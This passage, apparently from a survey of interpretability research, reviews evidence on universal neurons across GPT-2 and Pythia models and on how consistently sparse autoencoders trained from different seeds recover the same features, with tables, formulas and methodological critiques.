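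Gurnee and colleagues found that in all five GPT2-medium models, neurons that promote a group of tokens become more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress a group become much more common in the last layers. They found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models of different sizes. This is a looser kind of agreement than excess correlation measures, because models can share the pattern without having individual neurons that match.

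Neuron 945 in layer 23, the last layer of GPT2-medium, has some of the largest weights in the model, yet it barely changes any token's score directly. It works through layer normalisation, which divides the final vector by its own standard deviation before the model computes the scores. The neuron writes a large amount in a direction that has almost no direct effect on the scores. This increases the standard deviation, so all the scores shrink toward each other. If two tokens had scores of 4 and 2, the first would be about 7.4 times as likely as the second. With both scores halved, it would be only 2.7 times as likely.

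The neuron thus makes the model less certain without changing its ranking of the tokens much, and Gurnee and colleagues call it an entropy neuron. Neuron 2882 in layer 22 writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and makes the model more certain. Gurnee and colleagues found these effects by fixing each neuron's activation at chosen values. They also saw cases in which a higher activation of the entropy neuron lowered the uncertainty, so the real mechanism may be more complicated.

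Neuron 3594 in layer 4 reduces the output of an attention head, one of the units that compute attention in parallel within a layer. A head's attention proportions must add up to 1, and heads often put nearly all of their attention on the marker that begins the text. In the median head, the vector this marker contributes is 19.4 times shorter than the average for other tokens, so a head that attends only to the marker adds very little to the stream. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the neuron's positive contribution to one head in layer 5, the head attended less to the marker and its output grew.

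They ran these interventions on model a of GPT2-medium and found a second, more pronounced pair of entropy neurons in model a of GPT2-small. Finding such neurons in two sizes of the same architecture is some evidence that the mechanism recurs, but the matching experiment covers far more neurons and all five seeds.

### When universal neurons appear, and what happens without them

While Gurnee and colleagues studied finished models, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, studied five GPT2-small models, also from Stanford's collection, after 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps (25, 50 and 75% of training). They used 5 million tokens and the same rotated baseline, but they scored model a against each of the other models separately and averaged the resulting shares, so a neuron could count as universal with respect to one model and not another. The table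 gives the percentage of universal neurons at three thresholds.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

At every threshold, more than four fifths of the final share is present at the first checkpoint. Most universal neurons therefore appear during the first quarter of training, though the data cannot show when in that quarter. The headline figure depends heavily on the threshold, and raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 cuts the share in the table by almost a factor of five.

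Over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at the next checkpoint, compared with about 6% expected if the set changed at random. The rate was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in the middle of the network. This persistence is little evidence of convergence, because each network inherits its weights from its own earlier checkpoint.

To test whether universal neurons matter, Nandan and colleagues ablated them, setting their outputs to zero while the model ran. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose substantially, and the predicted probabilities shifted considerably. Removing only the first layer's universal neurons did far more damage than removing those of any deeper layer. Unigram neurons are concentrated in the first two layers of GPT2-medium. If the same is true of the small model, ablating the first layer's universal neurons may have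 deprived all later layers of basic information about which token is present.

The control for this experiment is hard to accept as described. Nandan and colleagues compared removing all universal neurons, about 5% of the total, with removing all the others, and report that removing the others changed the predictions only minimally. Taken literally, this means GPT2-small would work almost normally with one in twenty of its feed-forward neurons. That would be remarkable, and it is more puzzling because Gurnee and colleagues found that universal neurons are silent most of the time, while the others are active more often. Setting a silent neuron to zero changes almost nothing, so removing the others would be expected to have the larger effect.

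Nandan and colleagues describe no control that removes an equal number of non-universal neurons with similarly sized weights from the same layers. Without one, the damage could come from the universal neurons' large weights rather than from anything related to their having counterparts in other models. The ablations suggest that universal neurons contribute to the model's performance, but don't establish that they matter more than comparable neurons.

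### Do larger models have fewer universal neurons?

The difference between GPT2-small and GPT2-medium could mean that neurons match less often in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it open. They also measured Pythia-160M, which has as many neurons as GPT2-small:

| Model | Layers | Neurons per layer | Training text | Universal neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 12 | 3,072 | OpenWebText | 4.16% |
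| GPT2-medium | 24 | 4,096 | OpenWebText | 1.23% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 3,072 | The Pile | 1.26% |

Size can't be the whole explanation, since the two models of equal size differ by more than a factor of three. They also differ in training text and in how they encode position, and only the GPT-2 models used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. GPT2-small also has more neurons with similar weights, so several of its neurons may match the same feature. The two GPT-2 models are much closer in absolute numbers, with roughly 1,500 universal neurons in the small one and 1,250 in the medium one.

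Shi and colleagues (2026) also objected to the comparison because excess correlation is a difference between two maxima, and both may change with model size. If the best match among rotated neurons grows faster than the best match among real ones, the share of universal neurons falls even if the real matches are just as good. For example, a neuron with a raw match of 0.70 counts as universal when the baseline is 0.15 but not when it is 0.25. They make a similar criticism of calibrated CKA, where a rising chance level can reverse a trend.

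They propose subtracting a baseline that stays fixed across sizes, to separate changes in the baseline from changes in the neurons. They have not made this comparison, and it isn't obvious whether the baseline rises or falls with size. It would fall slightly with width in the idealised layer of uncorrelated neurons, from about 0.07 with 3,072 neurons to 0.06 with 4,096, because each rotated unit contains less of any one neuron. Real neurons are correlated, so their baseline has to be measured.

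A fixed baseline also has a drawback, because it no longer corrects for any real differences between the models in the level of chance matches. The most informative report would therefore give the raw matches, the rotated matches and the difference for each size. Until someone does this for several sizes of one model family, the percentages describe each model separately and do not show a trend with size.

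### Why features may be shared when neurons are not

The low percentages are for individual neurons, but two networks can share a feature that each spreads over many neurons. Longon and colleagues' formula shows how far the correlation between two neurons falls when one of them responds to several features, and it falls further when both do. If a neuron in each network responds equally to four independent features, and the two neurons share only one of them, their correlation is 0.25, well below the threshold even before any baseline is subtracted.

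The rotated baseline makes the measure even stricter. It discounts any agreement that remains when the axes are arbitrary, including the kind of shared subspaces that Li and colleagues found in image networks. This is the right correction for a study of neurons, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how many features the networks share.

Counting neurons can also overstate how many features the models share. Excess correlation uses semi-matching, so several neurons may have the same partner, and GPT2-medium contains many near-duplicates. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 neurons that respond to the beginning of a text. They suspect that the neurons in such groups either average out each other's errors or respond differently to rarer inputs. In either case, the 1,253 universal neurons may represent considerably fewer common features.

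Gurnee and colleagues took their result as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for analysing most of what a network does. Wang, Ge and colleagues found almost no matching neurons between Pythia and Mamba, which have different architectures, and this strengthens the case. Gurnee and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment with a learned dictionary of directions, which is more likely to contain the features the model uses.

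## Sparse autoencoders retrained on one model with new seeds

Replacing neurons with a learned dictionary, as Gurnee and colleagues suggested, adds a second source of randomness, the SAE's own starting weights. Suppose two SAEs trained on one network from different seeds agree on 40% of their latents. Two identical copies of that network, each with its own SAE, would also agree on about 40%, even though they share every feature. A score of 35% between two different networks would therefore be close to the score expected from identical ones. Without an SAE seed control, that 35% would look like evidence that most of their features differ.

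### Two dictionaries for the same activations

Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this control on several language models. Their main experiment used the output of the sixth feed-forward layer of Pythia-160M, a vector of 768 numbers. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the first 8 billion tokens of the Pile. Every SAE received the same data in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. The SAEs compute

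$$\hat x = D\,\mathrm{TopK}(Ex+e)+d,$$

where the rows of $E$ are the encoder vectors, the columns of $D$ are the decoder vectors, and $e$ and $d$ are learned offsets. TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents per token directly, whereas the ReLU SAEs described earlier rely on a penalty.

Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to match the latents of two SAEs one to one by cosine similarity, once with the decoder vectors and once with the encoder vectors. A latent counts as shared if both matchings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. All other latents are orphans, which the conference version calls "unpaired".

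Only 42% of the latents were shared. The cosines fell into two groups, close matches and poor ones. The average cosine was 0.72 where the encoder and decoder assignments agreed on a partner and 0.33 where they disagreed. Even 0.33 is above the chance level of about 0.16 for directions spread evenly over 768 dimensions, so some of the poor matches may still overlap slightly in what they represent.

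When Paulo and Belrose used semi-matching instead, the shared fraction stayed essentially the same, so competition for partners did not create the orphans.

The main percentages are the same in the preprint (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) and the conference paper. In the preprint, Paulo and Belrose also inferred that close to 60% of learned features could depend on the seed, but the conference paper omits this remark. An earlier blog post by EleutherAI, their research group, gave a shared fraction of about 53%.

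### Nine seeds

A latent with no counterpart in a second SAE might still have one in a third. To check this, Paulo and Belrose trained seven more SAEs, for a total of nine, and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine. This fraction declined slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that falls to zero.

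If every latent had the same 42% chance of finding a counterpart in each of the other eight SAEs, independently, about 1% of latents ($0.58^8$) would have no counterpart in any of them. The actual share is 35%, which means that some latents recur in many runs while others hardly ever do. The average overlap between two SAEs does not show this difference.

How often a latent fires partly explains whether it recurs across seeds. The most frequently active latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the rarest had none, but many orphans fired more often than some latents with counterparts in all eight. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) propose a geometric explanation, that the latents that don't recur lie in small subspaces that do recur.

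### Orphans with a clear meaning

Orphans might be failed latents that respond to no particular kind of text. To test this, Paulo and Belrose had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short explanation of each latent from 40 examples of text that activated it. The model then used the explanation to predict which of 200 new passages would activate the latent. Half of the passages did activate it, so guessing would give a score of 0.5.

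The average score was 0.72, and latents present in more SAEs tended to score higher. But a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE also had good explanations. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, seemed to respond to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English. In another pair, with a cosine similarity of 0.97, both latents responded to adverbs of frequency such as "often".

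Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for their contrast, so they show that interpretable orphans exist but not how common they are. As with the unmatched units in the image networks, the second SAE may have represented the citations with a combination of other latents. Still, anyone who trained only that SAE would have had no single latent for this pattern.

### What changes the overlap

Paulo and Belrose repeated the comparison with different SAE settings, layers and language models.

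| Change | Effect on the shared fraction |
|---|---|
| More latents | Falls |
| More active latents per token (higher $k$) | Falls |
| Longer training | Rises |
| ReLU or Gated SAE with a penalty, in place of TopK | Rises |
| An early layer or the last one, in place of a middle layer | Falls |

The largest model Paulo and Belrose tested was Llama 3.1 8B. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on one of its feed-forward layers, shared only 30% of their latents. Paulo and Belrose concluded that larger SAEs seem to diverge more.

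Some of this divergence may come from too little training. If $k$ of $N$ latents fire on each token, the average latent fires on a fraction $k/N$ of tokens. With the same $k$, an SAE with four times as many latents needs four times as much text for its average latent to fire the same number of times. In the Pythia experiments, Paulo and Belrose increased the number of latents but kept the training text at 8 billion tokens. Since longer training raised the overlap, more text might have brought the larger SAEs at least partway to the overlap of the smaller ones.

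Paulo and Belrose suggest that SAEs trained with different seeds disagree because the training objective has many local optima, which are solutions that no small change to the weights can improve. Different starting weights can lead to different optima. They argue that another explanation, feature absorption, is unlikely to be the main cause, because absorption increases with longer training whereas disagreement between seeds decreases. In absorption, a specific latent activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a latent for words beginning with L may not activate on "lion" because the SAE has a separate latent for that word.

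### Gemma Scope and its single seed

Gemma Scope is a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 language models. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues also used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents between SAEs on neighbouring layers of these models, and found good matches. DeepMind's interpretability team later told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the matches probably depended on the shared seed.

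Starting two SAEs from the same weights can produce matches between them in two ways. First, training may leave part of the starting weights in place. If a fraction $p$ of each trained vector's squared length still comes from a common starting vector, and the rest is unrelated, the cosine between the two trained vectors is $p$. With $p = 0.5$, two vectors that learned nothing in common would still have a cosine of 0.5. Second, the common start can lead both SAEs to the same one of many equally good dictionaries, even if no trace of the starting vectors remains.

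Some of the agreement between neighbouring layers is probably real, because each layer only adds to the residual stream it receives. But the Gemma Scope comparison can't separate that agreement from the effect of the seed. Inherited weights cause the same problem in comparisons between networks. Researchers comparing two published collections of SAEs need to know how both were initialised.

### Two findings on which SAEs are stable

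Before Paulo and Belrose's paper, SAEs had seemed much more consistent across seeds. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs on the residual stream of GPT2-small. For each latent, they took the highest cosine similarity with any latent in an SAE trained from another seed, and found that ordinary SAEs were similar across seeds. Paulo and Belrose put the overlap in this and another earlier study at more than 90%.

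They attribute the difference partly to the activation function and partly to smaller dictionaries. Dictionary size is a doubtful explanation for Braun and colleagues' result, because they started with 46,080 latents, more than Paulo and Belrose used on Pythia. About 26,000 of them were still alive after training (they fired at least once on 500,000 tokens). The activation function is the better explanation, since Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with ReLU than with TopK when they compared both on GPT-2.

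Braun and colleagues also found that how similar the features are across seeds depends on the training objective. They trained a second kind of SAE end to end, replacing the network's original activations with the SAE's output and training it only to keep the network's final predictions unchanged. These SAEs learned quite different features from different seeds, apparently because many different dictionaries can preserve the predictions. When the SAEs were also trained to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals, the features became similar again.

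Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, accept that SAEs often disagree but argue that the right choice of SAE and training settings can prevent much of it. They propose a score called the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $N$ decoder vectors $a_i$ and $a'_j$, it is

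$$\text{PW-MCC}=\max_{\pi}\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\cos\left(a_i,\,a'_{\pi(i)}\right)\right|,$$

the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching, ignoring sign. Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on 500 million tokens. They used the residual stream of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and three seeds, and that of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and two seeds.

| SAE | How it limits active latents | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
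|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ highest values for each token | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the highest values across a batch of tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | Penalty, with a separate gate for each latent | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka | BatchTopK with nested dictionaries | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | Penalty that changes form during training | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | Learned threshold for each latent | 0.49 | 0.74 |
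| Standard ReLU | Penalty on the sum of activations | 0.47 | 0.57 |

PW-MCC averages cosines without a cut-off and ignores the encoder, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that 82% of latents are shared. Song and colleagues do report that, for two TopK SAEs on Pythia, about 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. This criterion is looser than Paulo and Belrose's, but that probably doesn't fully explain the gap between 83% and Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

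Differences in the SAEs account for some of the gap. Song and colleagues used half as many latents on Pythia, and for each kind of SAE they selected the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC. For TopK on Pythia this was $k=20$, the lowest value they tried. Paulo and Belrose had found that fewer latents and a lower $k$ both increase the overlap, but they also trained their own SAEs for sixteen times as many tokens, which should have increased the overlap in their results. The two groups also took activations from different places in the network.

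Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs the most consistent across seeds and standard ReLU SAEs the least, while Paulo and Belrose found the reverse on GPT-2. Dead latents may partly explain the disagreement. Song and colleagues observed many latents that rarely or never fired in their standard SAEs, and PW-MCC includes them all. A dead latent has learned little, so it may match no better than chance. If 40% of latents were dead and had an average cosine of 0.15, while the working latents averaged 0.7, the score would be only 0.48.

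Neither group separates the effect of dead latents from real disagreement among working latents. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) offers one way to do this. It uses Paulo and Belrose's shared-feature criterion but filters out latents whose encoder and decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.1 or less. Reporting the overlap with and without dead latents would show whether TopK finds more reproducible features or just leaves fewer latents dead.

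### A useful decomposition or a list of true features?

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up a network's activations, but that its latents are not a complete, universal list of the features the network uses. Researchers who hope to check a model's safety by examining all its features would need a complete list, and no single SAE can provide one if each new seed adds interpretable latents.

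Song and colleagues reply that even a decomposition valued only for its usefulness is more useful if it is stable. In their experiments, matched latents with higher cosine similarity tended to have more similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10, and the average was 1.7 for pairs with the lowest cosines and 8.3 for those above 0.58. The most frequent features were also the most reproducible. In their TopK SAEs on Pythia, the average cosine rose from 0.51 for the rarest latents to 0.96 for the most common.

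Song and colleagues also argue theoretically that TopK SAEs can recover a unique dictionary. The argument requires that no two different combinations of $k$ latents produce the same activation vector, that the SAE reconstructs its inputs perfectly, and that the data contain a sufficiently varied set of combinations. Two dictionaries that meet these conditions must be identical apart from the order and scale of their latents. However, the theorem uses a set of $k\binom{N}{k}^2$ examples, which would be more than $10^{130}$ for the Pythia SAE. Song and colleagues therefore treat their scores on language models as evidence of approximate consistency, without claiming that the theorem guarantees it.

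The experiments with artificial data are more informative because the true features are known. In one test, the features were 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, with up to three active at once. TopK SAEs with 16 latents recovered nearly all of them, matching the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97. Standard SAEs averaged 0.63, which indicates little recovery, because two unrelated sets of 16 directions in 8 dimensions would score about 0.6 under the best matching.

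They then changed the number of latents relative to the number of true features:

| True features | Latents | Match with true features | Match between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

With twice as many latents as features, the SAEs found nearly all the true features but still disagreed with each other. The surplus latents had no features left to represent and became near-copies that differed between runs. The match with the true features counts only the best 80 latents, while the match between seeds counts all 160. With too few latents, each run had to leave out some features, and which ones it left out could vary.

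A true set of features could therefore exist even if SAEs trained with different seeds disagree. But the disagreement shows that a latent from one run may not belong to that set, which supports Paulo and Belrose's caution about interpreting a single SAE. Song and colleagues point out that even latents that are consistent across seeds can misrepresent the network, since two SAEs may make the same mistake.

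A claim about a whole set of latents may need less agreement between SAEs than a claim about a single latent. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks that solve physics equations and trained three SAEs on each. Matched latents had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but the study's measure of causal localisation was stable across physics networks trained with different seeds.

### How much data reproducible latents need

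In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million activation vectors and compared each with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They used Paulo and Belrose's criterion for shared latents. The table gives their results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. "Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder assignments agreed, regardless of their cosine similarity.

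| Activations | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction improved much sooner than overlap did. After training on only 5 million activations, the SAEs preserved the language model's predictions almost as well as the reference did, but the BatchTopK SAEs shared just 2% of their latents with it. An SAE can therefore reconstruct well without having found reproducible features. The shared fraction was still rising at 50 million activations, which fits Paulo and Belrose's finding that longer training increases the overlap.

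It is unclear how much of the increase comes from more varied data. Ghosh and colleagues say that they used each selected activation once and that they kept the number of training steps the same. These statements conflict, because with their batches of 2,048, one pass through 5 million activations takes about 2,400 steps, while one pass through 500 million takes about 244,000. If the smaller runs were shorter, the table shows the combined effect of less data and less training.

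The experiment is also not a seed control, and the SAEs may even have started from the same weights. Ghosh and colleagues give three examples of matched ReLU latents, and in two of them the latent has the same number in both SAEs (2782 and 1507). If the SAEs were initialised independently, with at least 16,384 latents each, matched latents should share a number at most about once in 16,384 pairs. A common start would make the "same partner" figures especially hard to interpret, because latents that had barely moved from their starting weights would still match. Measuring how much data independent runs need to agree would require a new seed for every SAE and a second 500-million run, to show how closely two fully trained SAEs match.

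## Why some sparse autoencoder features do not recur: 96 seeds compared

When a latent has no counterpart in a second SAE, the second SAE may not represent that pattern at all, or it may cover the same region of activation space with latents that point in other directions. A pairwise overlap, such as the 42% that Paulo and Belrose measured on Pythia, is consistent with either explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one network, which let them estimate how likely each latent is to recur and examine the ones that don't.

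### How often each latent comes back

The runs used TopK SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token, and was trained on a billion tokens of web text. All runs used the same activations in the same order, so only the SAEs' starting weights differed.

Gerasimov and colleagues chose one run as an anchor and compared each of its decoder vectors $e_i$ with the decoder vectors $e_j^{(k)}$ of the other 95 runs. The reappearance rate of latent $i$ is

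$$\hat p_i=\frac1{95}\sum_{k=1}^{95}\mathbf 1\left\{\max_j \cos\left(e_i,e_j^{(k)}\right)\ge 0.7\right\},$$

where the term in braces counts 1 if run $k$ contains a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7, and 0 if it doesn't. This is semi-matching, but one-to-one matching gave almost the same set of matched latents. With 95 comparisons, the standard error of each rate is at most about 5 percentage points. With eight, as in Paulo and Belrose's nine-seed experiment, it could be as high as 18.

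A feature is unstable if it reappears in at most 5% of the other 95 runs (4 or fewer) and stable if it reappears in at least 95% of them (91 or more).

The distribution of recurrence rates has two peaks. Many latents recur in nearly every run, a smaller group recurs in almost none, and the mean rate is about 0.75. In one of the study's tables, 9.8% of latents are unstable and 52.2% are stable, while in another, for the same layer and dictionary size, the figures are 8.0% and 44.7%. In both, more than a third of the latents fall between the two cut-offs, and the comparisons between stable and unstable latents exclude them.

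The mean rate of 75% is also the average overlap between the anchor and another run, but it isn't directly comparable to Paulo and Belrose's 42% for Pythia or 30% for Llama. Their matching rule also used the encoder vectors, and their dictionaries were larger and were trained on feed-forward layers instead of the residual stream. Dictionary size can change the result considerably. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the share of latents with a match in a second seed was 91.8% for SAEs with 512 latents and 54.5% for SAEs with 32,768, although the larger SAEs also had twice as many latents active at once.

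Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on other layers and models and found that the effect of size varied. The table gives the percentage of unstable features.

| Network | Layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9 | 16.1 | 8.8 |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
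| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2 | 9.6 | 46.8 |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4 | 7.7 | 11.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Quadrupling the dictionary size raised the share of unstable features from 6% to 47% in Pythia's layer 7, but cut it by more than half in GPT-2's layer 4. No single overlap figure therefore describes SAEs in general, or even the SAEs trained on one network.

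Longer training doesn't remove the unstable group. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training text from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share fell at first but levelled off at about 8%. Changing the type of SAE had a larger effect. With a similar number of active latents, ReLU SAEs had only 0.3% unstable features and 81% stable ones, though they explained 83% of the variance in the activations instead of 89%. This result agrees with Paulo and Belrose's comparison on GPT-2, but not with Song and colleagues' ranking.

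As a null baseline, Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a GPT-2 with random weights. Far fewer features were stable, and most were unstable, across a wide range of cosine cut-offs. Yet a language model could write explanations for these features that predicted well when they would fire. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that the network learned the feature, and checking whether the feature reappears across seeds is a useful second check.

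### Word fragments and phrases

Unstable features fire on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. These rates and the size of each group imply that about 3 of the 64 features active on a typical token are unstable and about 38 are stable.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Gerasimov and colleagues scored written explanations of the features much as Paulo and Belrose had, with Qwen3-32B as the language model. The explanations of stable features were perfect predictors 4.5 times as often as those of unstable features. Among features whose explanations predicted reasonably well, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of explanations for unstable features and 11.3% for stable ones. The word "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones.

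Typical unstable features respond to words that begin with "Tro" or contain "cran". Typical stable ones respond to reflexive pronouns, to "no longer" and similar negations, or to words that express uncertainty. The difference is clear enough that GPT-5, given 100 labelled explanations as examples, sorted another 100 into the two groups with 88% accuracy. The cause is less clear, because rarer features recur less often in general, and a feature for one word fragment is likely to be rare.

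To measure how much each group contributes, Gerasimov and colleagues set a random sample of stable features to zero and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones. They then computed the explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $h$ is the original activation vector, $\hat h$ the reconstruction from the remaining latents and $\bar h$ the average activation. Removing stable features lowered it much more. The same was true of GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced the original activations.

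The four-to-one ratio makes this a demanding test because stable features fire only about 2.4 times as often as unstable ones, so four unstable features together are active more often than one stable feature. However, the test doesn't control for activation strength, and more of the stable features have very high activations. It shows that unstable features contribute little individually, but not whether they are mistakes or parts of something that does recur.

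### The same plane with different latents

Suppose a network uses a plane within its activation space, and an SAE covers the plane with three decoder vectors of length 1, at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. A second SAE, trained from another seed, places its three vectors at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each vector in the first SAE is 60 degrees from two vectors in the second and 180 degrees from the third, so the cosines are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. No pair reaches 0.7, so all six latents count as unmatched.

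Both SAEs can nevertheless reconstruct every point in the plane. Latent activations can't be negative, but any point lies between two neighbouring vectors of either set, and a positive combination of those two reaches it. For instance, the vectors at 0 and 120 degrees add up to exactly the vector at 60 degrees:

$$(1,0)+\left(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\right)=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2\right).$$

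Which set is better depends on the data. If most points lie at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the first SAE needs one active latent per point and the second needs two, so strong enough sparsity pressure favours the first. If the points are spread evenly around the circle, neither set has an advantage, and the starting weights may determine which one an SAE learns.

Li and colleagues had described a similar situation in image networks, which shared subspaces but not the axes within them. Gerasimov and colleagues looked for it in their SAEs by measuring how many dimensions each group of decoder vectors occupies. They computed the group's singular values $\sigma_k$, which give its extent along successive perpendicular directions, and converted them into an effective rank:

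$$\mathrm{ER}=\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\right),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

A group of vectors that extends equally in $m$ perpendicular directions, and in no others, has an effective rank of $m$. With equal numbers of vectors from each group, the effective rank was about 450 to 500 for unstable features (59 to 65% of the full 768 dimensions) and about 620 for stable ones (80 to 81%).

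They then took the subspace spanned by the main directions of one run's unstable features and measured how much of the decoder vectors of another run's unstable features lay in it. This subspace captured nearly as much of those vectors as one built from the second run's own unstable features. A classifier trained to identify unstable features from their decoder vectors also worked about equally well on other runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of unstable features found, was between 0.67 and 0.73. If a tenth of the features are unstable, labelling every feature unstable would give an F1 score of 0.18.

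These results support the idea that unstable features recur as a group, but the subspace has 450 dimensions, far more than the two of a plane. A random subspace of that size would contain 59% of the squared length of an average vector. All the runs also learned from the same activations, which probably vary more in some directions than in others, and this alone could make the subspaces similar. The large subspace may consist of many small ones in which SAEs can learn different latents, but measuring all unstable features together can't show this.

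### A synthetic test

Gerasimov and colleagues tested the mechanism on artificial data with known features. They created 100 feature directions in 32 dimensions, 80 of them generic and 20 lying in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 features in the plane reappeared in only about 25% of other runs. The SAEs still agreed on the plane itself better than chance.

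Rotation within the plane probably doesn't explain all of this. If each run had three evenly spaced latents at a random angle, about three quarters would still have a match above 0.7. With four or more, all of them would. If the synthetic test used the same cut-off, the learned latents probably also included some directions from outside the plane. Rotation matters much more in larger subspaces. In ten dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.7 less than 1% of the time.

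The 20 directions in the plane were real features of the data, even though the SAEs didn't find them individually. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by selecting data points on which exactly one unstable latent was active and subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. The remainders clustered around the true directions. The method requires knowing how many such features there are, so it isn't a practical fix. Still, the result shows that the data can contain true features even when latents fail to recur. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that the synthetic model shows how instability can arise, but doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a language model has this cause.

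### Can several dictionaries be equally valid?

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel et al., 2026) argues that some concepts may have no single correct set of directions. Its examples, such as temperature, colour and the days of the week, vary continuously or in a cycle. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for such a concept lie along a curve or surface, which the paper calls a manifold. Moving an activation from "Wednesday" toward "Thursday" changes the model's predictions smoothly, so the model appears to use this geometry.

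An SAE can represent a manifold in two ways. A small group of latents can span the whole subspace that contains it, with all of them active along the manifold, or each latent can cover one stretch of it. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE and found an inefficient mixture of the two, in which many latents overlapped. For the manifold of calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that depended on the last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

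If a manifold has no natural dividing points, two SAEs can divide it at different places and be equally right. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains earlier findings of instability. A direct test would have to compare groups of latents across seeds. The cosine between decoder vectors may be a poor way to form those groups. In Bhalla and colleagues' tests on colours, days and temperature, it failed to show which latents belonged together, and measures of which latents fire together did better.

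Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, reached a related conclusion by changing the size of the dictionary instead of the seed. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit can be broken into smaller ones). On GPT-2, larger SAEs contained latents that smaller ones lacked. For example, an SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", and the nearest latents in an SAE half that size had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3.

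Larger dictionaries also merged features that smaller ones kept apart. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three colours and three shapes. An SAE can represent every coloured shape using six latents with two active at a time, or using nine latents, one for each combination, with only one active at a time. A penalty on activity therefore favours latents such as "blue square" over separate ones for "blue" and "square". They also trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a large one, and this second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and German.

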